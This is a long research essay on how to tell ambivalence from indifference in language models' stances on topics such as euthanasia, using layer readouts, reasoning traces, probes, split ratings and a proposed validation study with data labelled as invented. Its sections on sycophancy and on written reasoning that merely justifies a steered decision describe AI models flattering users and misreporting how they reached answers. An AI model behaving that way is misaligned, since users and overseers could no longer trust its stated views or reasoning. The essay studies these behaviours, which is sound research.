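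Whether the favoured answer changed across layers depended on the model's size. On questions about capitals, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one at the end. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the tempting city throughout, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, favoured the correct one throughout. A large model may therefore show no switch on a question where a smaller model does.

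Hu and colleagues also compared measures taken across the layers with human data, including computer-mouse paths from 108 people who had classified the same animals. In many combinations of model and task, adding these measures to the final probabilities improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times or mouse movements. In many others, the measures explained almost nothing, and on the animal task larger models did worse than smaller ones.

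### Adapting the measures to evaluations

Whether euthanasia is good or bad has no agreed correct answer, so a researcher has to measure against the model's final answer. D(ℓ) is now the log-odds of "good" over "bad" at layer ℓ. The final answer is ahead at the last layer by definition, so the formula for change of mind reduces to the rejected answer's largest lead at any layer, or 0 if it never led. This is close to what pull measures in a mouse path. Time to decision becomes the first layer from which the final answer stays ahead.

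The values of D in this table are invented, for a model with 32 layers.

| Stance | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Change of mind | Decided from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univalent, favourable | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +4.0 | 0 | Layer 8 |
| Ambivalence, unfavourable side first | −0.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 | Layer 24 |
| Ambivalence, both sides together | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | Layer 32 |
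| Indifference | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | Layer 32 |

The last two rows are identical because D is a difference. Reading it at 32 layers amounts to using 32 bipolar scales, and two strong evaluations that grow at the same rate cancel out on all of them. Measuring the probabilities of "good" and "bad" separately doesn't solve this. If both are low, the model may be about to begin its answer with some other word. If the prompt allows only those two words, their probabilities add up to nearly 1 at the last layer, however strong the evaluations are.

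A large swing isn't conclusive either. One of the two words may be more common and so lead in the middle layers whatever the subject. Instructions can also produce a swing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that when a 28-layer model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. A model trained to avoid harsh verdicts might show the same rise and fall for "bad" even if it has no favourable evaluation of the subject. Researchers therefore need dull subjects as a control here too.

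The lens can also miss a conflict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens assumes an earlier layer's activations are already in the format that the final step expects. An evaluation stored in another format would leave D near zero. Hu and colleagues checked some of their models with a *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer, and got similar results. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite whatever token leads at layer 10, so a lead there doesn't show that the model uses that token.

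### When models settle on an option

More recent experiments suggest that the layer where an answer settles depends more on the model than on the question. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions from four collections and ranked the option letters at every layer. They looked for the layer where the letter the model finally chose rose most sharply in rank, on average.

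For Qwen3 4B this was layer 25 of 36 on all four collections, which ranged from common sense to graduate-level science. Before that layer, the leading letter was right about a quarter of the time, no better than chance. On the common-sense questions, accuracy then jumped from 26% to 87%. For Mistral 7B it was layer 20 of 32 on every collection, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 18 of 32 on all but the hardest one. Further training on similar questions barely changed the layer.

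A late decision is therefore weak evidence of conflict, because a model may settle on an answer at about the same depth for easy questions. These figures average over 100 questions at a time, which could hide differences between questions. They also track answer letters, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that a middle layer might represent an option in some other form. If the early ranking of "A" and "B" is close to random, a switch between them means little. Tracking words with their own meaning, such as "good" and "bad", is safer.

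Moral judgements seem to form late as well. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used a different lens and found that the gap between "permissible" and its alternatives reached half its final size 60% to 90% of the way through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. Answers to moral, other normative and purely descriptive questions formed in no consistent order.

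*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), the nearest study to one that deliberately induces ambivalence, compares models trained on contradictory facts about invented people with models trained on consistent ones. The entropy of the predictions fell at the same rate in both through the middle layers and differed only from layer 40, near the end of the stack, so a researcher who looked only at the middle layers would have missed the contradiction. To test directly whether ambivalence can be told apart from indifference across layers, researchers could repeat the experiment with opposed evaluations instead of contradictory facts and add a model trained on nothing about the person.

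### Length, reversals and lists of considerations

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The length of that reasoning can vary widely, and it is the obvious substitute for response time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) uses length this way for dilemmas about content moderation. It cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between length and people's response times on seven kinds of reasoning task.

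Other results are weaker. On a set of abstract puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small models from scratch on the steps of a search algorithm, so that the difficulty of each problem was known. It found that length was only loosely related to difficulty.

Length also depends on factors unrelated to difficulty. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people's response times correlated at 0.67 with question length, and the analysis had to remove this effect before comparing people with models. Models also differ from one another. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini took fewer steps than GPT-5 on moral questions but wrote more in total. Researchers should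 therefore compare topics within one model, using questions of equal length.

Even then, length has the same weakness as response time. A model may write at length about euthanasia because it has strong evaluations on both sides, because the question is complicated, or because its training text contains a lot about the subject. An indifferent model might also write at length if nothing in its reasoning favours an answer.

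Reversals seem more promising, since a text that argues for legalisation and then against it resembles a curved mouse path. A researcher should count only the points at which the favoured answer changes, because words such as "wait" and "but" are too common to mark these changes reliably. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 such words per response across 6,023 responses, and 96% contained "wait" more than once.

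There is some evidence that genuine reversals reflect what happens inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from partly finished reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift between answers. But the results were inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as the shift. A reversal in the text is therefore better evidence that an answer was unsettled at some point than it is evidence of when the answer changed.

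A list of considerations for and against is the least informative of the three because, like split ratings, it may only summarise the public debate. It matters more whether the considerations affect the answer.

### Text that follows a decision

Written reasoning sometimes can't show how an answer forms, because the answer is largely fixed before the model writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the model along the probes' directions often reversed the answer, much more often than steering by the same amount in unrelated directions.

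Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions about whether to use a software tool. Steering the models changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision, with no sign of resistance. Likewise, a model could write a one-sided essay when its initial choice was nearly even, or a balanced essay when its choice was already settled.

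How much the text contributes depends on the task. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with another model that read the reasoning so far and tried to name the answer. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes were accurate long before the other model was. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, though a gap remained for GPT-OSS 120B. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when a model had to choose one of four directions to move, only 37% of decisions had settled before the text first mentioned a candidate move.

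These tasks differ from questions about values. A question about euthanasia might resemble recall if post-training has taught the model a stock position, or a hard science question if the model has to combine many considerations. Researchers can find out which by measuring the model's preference repeatedly as it writes its reasoning.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when Qwen3 4B settled on an answer to simple arithmetic questions. They had the model write several lines before giving a verdict, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even. After every token they calculated δ, the log-odds that the model would continue with "yes" over "no". They counted the preference as settled once δ was at least 2 in the direction of the eventual answer (a probability of at least 88%) and never changed sign again.

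The preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. When the task was to compare two sums, it settled only about five tokens into the response. The preference also settled early for eight of the wrong answers, since the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is right. This makes it suitable for evaluations, but a model whose δ never reaches 2 in either direction counts as unsettled and could be either ambivalent or indifferent.

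### Interrupting the reasoning

How δ moves may be more useful than when it settles. To track this, a researcher could let the model reason about euthanasia, cut the text off after each paragraph, ask for "yes" or "no", and record δ. Nobody has yet run this test on evaluations, and the values below are invented.

| Stance | Before any reasoning | After a paragraph in favour | After a paragraph against | At the end |
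|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence, still open | 0 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Ambivalence, settled beforehand | +3.0 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| Indifference | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Indifference, but answers follow the text | 0 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.3 |

A wide swing in both directions fits ambivalence, and it would show up even if δ is close to zero at the start and the end. A flat path doesn't rule out ambivalence, because the model may have settled the matter before writing, as in the second row, in which case it would also look univalent.

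The first and last rows are the same because a model with no evaluations of its own may shift its answer to match whatever it has just written. Researchers can check for this by inserting paragraphs with considerations the model never raises on its own, and by running the same test on wall paint. If δ shifts as much for wall paint as for euthanasia, the shift on euthanasia isn't evidence of ambivalence.

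The test requires the answer probabilities and the complete reasoning, so in practice it needs an open model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) obtained the full reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models, but only summaries from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A summary may omit reversals or make them look neater than they were, and it doesn't let a researcher stop the reasoning partway to see which answer the model would have given.

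## Trained neutrality, refusal, ignorance and sycophancy

A model may give a middling answer because its developer trained it to, because it is declining to answer, or because it has no information about the subject. A model that agrees with every user can also look balanced once a researcher averages over users who disagree. Many of the tests described so far would mistake these cases for ambivalence (strong evaluations on both sides) or indifference (weak ones).

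### What developers ask for on contested questions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's frequently revised rulebook for its models. The October 2025 version, since replaced, used euthanasia as an example of a moral question on which a model should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance" (OpenAI, 2025). Under that version, a model should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality where nothing is in dispute. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should simply answer yes.

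The sample answers in that version show how *trained neutrality*, declining to take a side because training or instructions call for it, can look like indifference or ambivalence. OpenAI approved two replies to a user who asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. In one, the model denies having any opinion. In the other, it calls the topic complex and gives the arguments of both camps. A researcher who classified answers by their content might record the first as indifference and the second as ambivalence, although both follow the same rule. When a user insists that the model pick a side, the model's approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". An even split or a steady "yes" under forced choice could therefore be a learned way to avoid the question.

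OpenAI also asked models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A model that follows this rule will summarise the public debate by design, and split ratings have the same problem.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

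According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), every rule in the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority. No instruction can override rules at the highest level, while context alone can override those at the lowest. In the 2025 version, objectivity was one level above the lowest, so users could switch it off only with an explicit request, not a hint.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, has a similar aim. According to a passage reproduced in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should err on the side of providing balanced information about politics and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. A pharmacist who never mentions abortion at the counter may have a firm opinion about it, be torn, or not care.

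Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, so trained neutrality is a likely explanation when one of them gives a balanced answer about politics, but a researcher still has to test it.

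### Looking for a stance behind the neutrality

Since post-training teaches the neutrality, researchers can compare the post-trained model with its base model, the version before post-training. Developers of open models often release both. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer as an assistant, so the researcher should give both versions the same questionnaire, with a few harmless items already filled in, and compare the probabilities each gives to the possible ratings for the next item.

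Suppose the base version gives euthanasia a P of 3.2 and an N of 3.0 on the scale from 0 to 4, and the post-trained version gives 0.4 and 0.3. Post-training has changed the answers, but it may have hidden two strong evaluations or weakened them. Probes for P and N, trained separately on each version, could help show which. If the probes on the post-trained version still easily separate favourable from unfavourable texts, and both readings for euthanasia stay high, the evaluations have probably survived.

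The base model is an awkward standard, though, because it predicts what some writer would write. It may give half its probability to the answers of firm supporters and half to those of firm opponents, in which case it is imitating two kinds of people, neither of them ambivalent. The evaluative space grid would show this, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) would both be likely and (4, 4) would not.

Researchers can compare topics even with a closed model. Trained neutrality should depend on whether a topic is politically contested, while ambivalence should depend on how strong the reasons are on each side. Politically contested topics usually have strong reasons on both sides, so researchers need topics with only one of these features.

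| | Strong reasons on both sides | Little depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politically contested | Legalising euthanasia | Naming a car park after a living politician |
| Not politically contested | Repainting the lost face in a damaged fresco | Choosing between two colours of paper clip |

Trained neutrality explains most of the pattern if a model is neutral about euthanasia and the car park but has a definite opinion about the fresco. It explains little if the model is neutral about euthanasia and the fresco but takes a side on the car park. Dilemmas from a user's private life make poor controls because models may be trained to stay neutral on those too. In the 2025 Spec, the approved reply to someone who wonders whether to leave a boyfriend is that only the user can decide. The Spec also discourages definitive medical, legal and financial advice.

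A stance may also appear in work where nobody asks the model for an opinion. Suppose a model has to shortlist grant applications for an invented foundation, and some come in pairs that differ only in whether the applicant campaigns for or against legal euthanasia. If the model has no leaning and picks independently each time, each side should win between 40 and 60 of 100 pairs about 95% of the time. If the side for legal euthanasia won 64, that would suggest a favourable leaning that the model's neutral answers didn't reveal.

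An even result is harder to interpret. It could come from ambivalence, indifference or a rule about treating applicants fairly, which the 2025 Spec also contained. The researcher could then give one application a slightly lower budget and see whether that settles the choice, as in the small-improvement test. The nearest existing evidence is that Radharapu and colleagues' models tended to declare a winner between opposed essays, although some of those verdicts may reflect writing quality.

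### Stances that an instruction creates

Telling a model to drop its neutrality and say what it really thinks may create the stance that its answer seems to reveal.

This is obvious when the instruction names a side. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model answers "No" and argues the point, and nobody would take this for its own stance. An instruction that names no side still favors a certain kind of text. People who say they are about to be candid rarely go on to write that they have no opinion, and a model learns from what people write. An indifferent model may therefore give a firm verdict because the prompt favors one. An ambivalent model may do the same and leave out half of its evaluation.

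The researcher can at least word the instruction to allow every result, for example by asking for the model's own evaluation "even if it is mixed or you have none". The researcher should also use the same instruction with trivial questions, such as which colour of paper clip is best. If the model gives firm opinions on those too, the instruction is producing opinions whatever the topic.

It also helps to use several instructions. If a model supports legal euthanasia in 90% of samples when told to answer as a blunt friend but in 35% when told to answer as a frank expert, the stance comes from the roles. Similar results from both would be better evidence that the model itself has a leaning, although blunt friends and frank experts may lean the same way in the training text. The leaning is more credible if it also appears in tasks such as the grant applications, where no instruction overrides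 the model's trained neutrality.

### Refusals are missing data

A model that answers "neutral" has given a position on the scale, but if it declines to answer, its stance could be anywhere. The wording often makes the two hard to tell apart. For example, "I'd rather stay neutral, but here are some facts" contains the word "neutral" but is a refusal to take a position. There is reason to expect such answers from OpenAI's models, because under the 2025 Spec they were discouraged from refusing to discuss a polarising topic but were also supposed to avoid taking a stance on moral questions.

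Many analyses leave refusals out, which is harmless only if the model refuses at random. Suppose a model is asked about euthanasia 100 times and refuses 60 times. It supports legalisation in 30 of the other answers and opposes it in 10. Without the refusals, support is 75%. But if the model had answered every time, support could have been anything from 30% to 90%. In general, if r is the share of refusals and f is the share of support among the remaining answers, the full share lies between

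(1 − r)f and (1 − r)f + r.

The width of this range is r, so more samples don't narrow it unless the model refuses less often.

Dropping refusals can also hide ambivalence across a set of topics. Suppose a model is ambivalent about 30 of 40 contested topics and 3 of 60 uncontested ones, or 33 of 100 in all. It refuses to discuss 32 of the contested topics, including 24 it is ambivalent about. Dropping those 32 leaves 9 cases of ambivalence among 68 topics, so the apparent rate falls from 33% to 13%. Counting the refusals as midpoints would be no better, because it would add 32 neutral answers. It is better to report 9 cases among the 68 answered topics and a possible range of 9 to 41 among all 100.

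A model can refuse just one half of a split rating. For example, it might rate how favourable its evaluation of a religion is but decline to rate how unfavourable it is. Replacing the missing N with a zero would then record a univalent stance that the model never reported.

A researcher can find out what a model is declining to do by asking about the same subject in a different way. A model that explains which countries allow euthanasia and what their laws require, but won't rate euthanasia, is withholding an evaluation. If it declines the factual questions too, the subject itself triggers the refusal. Reading the answer probabilities doesn't solve the problem of refusals, because if the ratings from 0 to 4 have a combined probability of only 0.02, the expected rating describes only the rare cases when the model doesn't refuse.

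### Not knowing enough to evaluate

Ignorance is easy to confuse with indifference because both can produce low positive and negative ratings. An indifferent model has the information it needs to evaluate something, such as a stapler, but its evaluations are weak. An ignorant model lacks that information, and if it learned more, it might be favourable, unfavourable, ambivalent or indifferent.

Invented objects show how a model rates something it cannot know about. The researcher makes up a policy, such as "the Harwick amendment", checks that nothing by that name exists, and asks the model for P and N. If the model gives (0, 0), low ratings alone can't show indifference. If it gives (2.5, 2.4), perhaps because amendments usually have supporters and opponents, then similar ratings for a real policy are no evidence of ambivalence. The researcher should use many invented names, because each has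 associations of its own. Obscure real objects are also useful because their names don't look invented.

A knowledge check can then separate subjects the model knows from those it doesn't. In separate conversations, the researcher might ask five factual questions about each subject, with four answers to choose from. A model that guessed would get at least four right only 1.6% of the time. The check should include the invented objects, with "no such thing exists" as an option, because a model that confidently describes the Harwick amendment would also give confident ratings of things it knows nothing about. Passing isn't quite enough, since a model may know when a law was passed and who proposed it but not what it did.

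Another test is to compare the model's ratings before and after giving it a few balanced facts about the subject. Facts about staplers should change the ratings little, because the model already knew them. The same number of facts about the Harwick amendment should change the ratings if the facts matter to the model at all.

| State | Knowledge check | P and N before the description | P and N after it |
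|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Fails | Low, or typical of that kind of object | Can change a good deal |
| Indifference | Passes | Both low | Both still low |
| Ambivalence | Passes | Both high | Both still high |

These are predictions, and the last two rows assume that the description repeats what the model knows.

### Agreeing with both sides

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the user's opinion is. To detect it, the researcher writes two prompts that are identical except that the user supports legal euthanasia in one and opposes it in the other. The user should state the opinion without giving reasons, since reasons could legitimately change the answer. A third version leaves the opinion out.

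Deference to the user works like the lean towards whichever option comes first. If g is the model's own leaning towards "yes" and β is its deference, both in log-odds, the log-odds of a "yes" are g + β when the user is a supporter and g − β when the user is an opponent. With g at 0.2 and β at 2, the model answers "yes" to 90% of supporters and 14% of opponents. The average is 52%, which looks like a balanced stance. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives g, and half their difference gives β.

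A large β does not rule out ambivalence. A user's opinion may make one side of a mixed stance more prominent, as a news report does for a voter. An indifferent model may also defer, because it has no reason not to. Split ratings in the matched prompts are more informative than β. The numbers here are invented.

| User's opinion | Sycophantic model (P, N) | Ambivalent model (P, N) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | (3.7, 0.6) | (3.5, 3.0) |
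| Against | (0.5, 3.8) | (3.1, 3.4) |
| Average | (2.1, 2.2) | (3.3, 3.2) |

The ambivalent model keeps both evaluations whoever is asking, while the sycophantic model never has both ratings high at once. Across all its conversations, the sycophantic model's average evaluation of each side would be moderate, and its collected arguments would include strong points for and against.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 353 opinions, taken from tweets, about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed one opinion to a friend of the user and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The researchers asked the questions in six languages and had GPT-4o classify the answers.

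| Model | English: agree, disagree, neutral | Arabic: agree, disagree, neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3%, 4%, 93% | 21%, 27%, 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18%, 11%, 71% | 45%, 0%, 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11%, 62%, 27% | 36%, 55%, 9% |

The neutral category mixes several states, including declining to evaluate a claim and giving it a mixed evaluation. GPT-4o was instructed to label an answer neutral whenever it "avoids taking a clear stance, provides both sides, or does not commit". When Claude declined to take a stance on abortion and offered factual information, the answer counted as neutral, with the explanation that the model was "aware of conflicting viewpoints". GPT-4o mini's answer to the claim that this is the last generation able to address climate change also counted as neutral, although it evaluated the claim as both compelling and debatable.

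Two people checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with all of them. This shows that GPT-4o applied the categories as intended, but not whether "neutral" is a single state. A better scheme would have separate codes for refusals, lists of other people's views, the model's own mixed evaluations, statements that it doesn't care, and statements that it doesn't know.

The results are also weak evidence of sycophancy, because the prompts attributed the opinions to a friend rather than the user and did not pair them with matched opposites. A model that agrees that men and women should have equal rights may do so whatever the user thinks. GPT-4o mini's results in Arabic suggest sycophancy more strongly, because it never disagreed with an opinion even though the set includes opposed views of abortion. But it could have agreed with one side and stayed neutral towards the other.

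The share of Claude's answers that were neutral fell from 93% in English to 52% in Arabic. Much of its neutrality in English therefore seems to depend on the language of the question, which is hard to explain by indifference to the subjects themselves. Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that developers' measures against sycophancy work better in English and other widely used languages, and that cultural norms in the training data also play a part.

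### The objection that there is no stance to measure

A more basic objection to results like these is that a model may have no stance on euthanasia at all and may just produce whatever answer suits the prompt. Khan and colleagues came close to concluding this about models' survey answers.

The multilingual results give the objection some support. GPT-4o mini agreed with 33% of the opinions in exactly one language out of six. Given how often it agreed in each language, that figure would have been about 39% if its answers in different languages were unrelated, and 21% if it always accepted an opinion from one language in every language where it agreed more often. The result is closer to what unrelated answers would give. Some of the inconsistency may come from translation and random sampling, though, and a model could still have a stable stance within each language.

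Stability across paraphrases can answer the objection only if P and N are each stable. A stable overall rating isn't enough, because a model with a stock refusal or a trained "neutral" may be the most stable of all. Across many wordings, P and N should both stay high for an ambivalent model and both stay low for an indifferent one. The variation between wordings should also be small compared with the differences between topics. The prompts should vary in format, language and the user's opinion as well as in word choice. If P and N are stable in English but not in Arabic, the claim should be limited to English.

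The paraphrases must also keep the meaning. "Letting doctors end a patient's life on request" is close to "legalising euthanasia", but "letting doctors kill the sick" adds an objection. An ambivalent model's overall rating may well change with the loaded version, since one-sided considerations should affect it. Large changes between neutral synonyms, however, are evidence against the model having a stance.

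Even perfectly stable ratings could describe the model's own evaluations, the public debate or a rule from post-training, so researchers still need to compare them with ratings on other topics and with the model's choices in tasks. If P instead runs from 0 to 4 as the wording changes, the model isn't indifferent, because an indifferent model would give low ratings every time. Researchers should record that it has no stable stance on the subject rather than average its ratings into a moderate score.

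## A complete test with worked numbers

No single measure described so far can establish that a model is ambivalent or indifferent. But a small team could run several of them together on one open model, such as Gemma 4 31B or Qwen 3.6 35B, both of which Chawla and colleagues used. The study proposed here combines split ratings, a choice with separate answers for conflict and indifference, prompts that cancel the considerations on one side, and a pair of probes. It has no experimental results yet, and the data in the worked example are invented.

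Researchers seldom combine checks in this way. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. For eight tasks the researchers reported no validation, and for 28 of the other 42 they checked only one aspect of validity.

### Topics with an expected result

In *known-groups validation*, researchers apply a measure to groups they already have reason to think are different, and check whether the scores differ as expected. Here the groups are sets of topics.

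| Group | Examples | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Contested and weighty | Legalising euthanasia, building nuclear power stations | High P and high N, if the model resembles people who are torn |
| Trivial | Painting park benches green, using round paper clips | Low P and low N |
| Clearly one-sided | Clean drinking water, child labour | One rating high, the other low |
| Obscure | A small town's by-law, an invented amendment | The model fails a knowledge check |

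The expected results have to come from a source other than the model. If the team chose its trivial topics because the model rated them low, further low ratings would confirm nothing.

Ratings by people are the obvious outside source for such groups. Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, collected split ratings of 796 pictures from 3,232 people. They used the ratings to try to predict whether a picture belonged to a univalent group (fruit), a neutral one (starchy foods such as bread) or one of two ambivalent ones (meat and sweets). With only a bipolar rating, the statistical model never classified a neutral picture correctly. Adding Griffin's ambivalence score raised the share of variation the model explained from 53% to 73%.

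However, the neutral group was a poor example of indifference. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the starchy foods 73 for positivity and 31 for negativity on average, not far from the 78 and 26 they gave fruit. The foods counted as neutral only because their Griffin score was close to zero, so a team should choose its trivial topics by P and N instead.

Averages can also hide disagreement between raters. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined ratings of 14,592 nouns from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Almost all nouns with an average near 3 had a standard deviation of at least 1, so most of these averages came from disagreement rather than a shared view that the word was in between. Similarly, a topic can average 2 out of 4 on both sides because half the raters see only good in it and half see only bad. The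 team should therefore count the individuals who gave high ratings to both sides.

A deeper weakness of human ratings is that a model may differ from people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes that a questionnaire does not measure the same underlying property in models as it does in people. If the model appears indifferent to euthanasia, either the measure has failed or the model really is indifferent.

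A model trained to have a known stance would help here. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly drawn weights for the attributes of each option. The weights behind the models' later choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design, with random weights so that a model can't describe its preferences correctly by guessing what people usually like.

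The team could train a copy of its own model on choices between invented water pumps, with a weight of +3 for being silent, −3 for being hard to repair and 0 for colour. A silent pump that is hard to repair and a pump described only by its colour then both have a net value of 0, but the first has an intensity of 6 and the second an intensity of 0. If the measures don't distinguish these two pumps, there is little reason to trust them on euthanasia. Success would be weaker evidence for the ratings than for the other measures, because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains, such training may also teach the model facts about its preferences that it can repeat without any access to how it chooses.

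### The order of work

1. Write down the prompts, the rules for reading answers, the rate of refusal that rules out a topic, and the method for setting thresholds.
2. Give the model a knowledge check on all 80 topics, 20 from each group.
3. Run the four measures on the trained copy, to see whether they work when the answer is known.
4. Run them on half the topics in each group, and use these to set the thresholds.
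5. Run them on the other half, and classify each topic.
6. Compare the measures with one another.
7. Repeat the test, unchanged, on a second model.

This order guards against the team's own temptations. The model starts every conversation afresh, so its memory is not a concern. For the last step, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends committing to a model that has not been released yet, because nobody can have adjusted the prompts to suit it. The plan has to define the eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to tell which release qualifies.

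With ten test topics in a group, the team might require eight correct classifications in each of the trivial and one-sided groups. A rule that picked among four labels at random would reach eight only 0.04% of the time. But eight out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, so ten topics can show that a measure works but not how often it fails. The contested group has no pass mark because the team is trying to find out the model's stance on those topics.

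For the split ratings, the team can use the ten wordings and two scale directions proposed earlier, but it should ask about several topics at once. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When each amount had its own conversation, Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £2 or less at an average of 76% of the maximum. A stapler rated alone might likewise get ratings close to those for euthanasia. When two other models rated all the amounts in one list, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. A topic's rating in a list depends on the other topics, so each list should contain two topics from every group, in shuffled order, with P and N still in separate conversations.

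Reading the answer probabilities removes the need for repeated sampling. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the two methods in seven models and found that expected ratings calculated from the probabilities correlated at 0.999 with averages over 30 samples.

Each prompt asks whether to adopt a policy and also offers the five reasons for not choosing as options. Four wordings and seven rotations of the options make 28 prompts per topic, with every option appearing in every position equally often. This balancing matters a good deal for some models. On Buchanan and Foster's index of how evenly a model treats two identical portfolios, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored 0.000.

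For the intervention, the model gives an overall rating from 0 to 8 under five conditions: no assumption, an assumption that cancels the objections, one that cancels the benefits, and each of two irrelevant assumptions. The team records activations in the condition with no assumption, so it needs no further prompts about the topics for the probes.

The two probes may need different layers. Venkatesh located negative content in early layers and positive content in later ones. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that positive words were easier to read than negative ones in early layers and harder in late ones. These results don't strictly conflict, because Venkatesh altered activations and the other study only read them, but the team can't safely fix a layer in advance based on them. It should choose a layer for each probe using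 separate texts unrelated to the 80 topics.

With the obscure topics left out of the intervention, the full test takes about 8,600 prompts, a thirtieth of the number of responses Contreras collected. Writing good assumptions for 60 topics will probably take longer than running the model.

### Two topics with the same midpoint

The decision rule adapts Flanigan and Si's two thresholds to split ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Let r be P + N and k be P − N.

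- *Indifference*: r is below 2.5.
- *Ambivalence*: r is at least 5, and |k| is less than 0.25r.
- *Univalent stance*: r is at least 2.5, and |k| is at least 0.25r.
- *Undetermined*: everything else.

Flanigan and Si use one threshold for r. This example uses two, 2.5 and 5, so that a moderate stance such as (2, 2), which falls between them, doesn't count as ambivalence. The lower threshold comes from the trivial topics in the first half, and the upper one comes from the trained copy. Taking the upper one from the contested topics would assume that the model is ambivalent about them.

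A topic also counts as undetermined if the 95% interval for r or k crosses a boundary, or if refusals make up more than half of the answer probability. The ratings and the intervention must both support a classification, and the choice and the probes can only overturn it. They overturn ambivalence if the model picks the indifference option more often than the conflict option, or if either probe scores below 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the average for trivial topics and 1 is the average for the strong side of one-sided topics. The opposite results overturn indifference.

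| Invented data | Legalising euthanasia | Painting park benches green |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, 0 to 8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| P and N | 3.3 and 3.2 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| r (95% interval) | 6.5 (6.1 to 6.9) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| k (95% interval) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| Overall rating, objections cancelled | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Overall rating, benefits cancelled | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Swing, less 0.3 for irrelevant assumptions | 3.8 (3.4 to 4.2) | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) |
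| r implied by the swing | 6.3 (5.2 to 7.6) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.8) |
| Chose "strong reasons for each option" | 58% | 4% |
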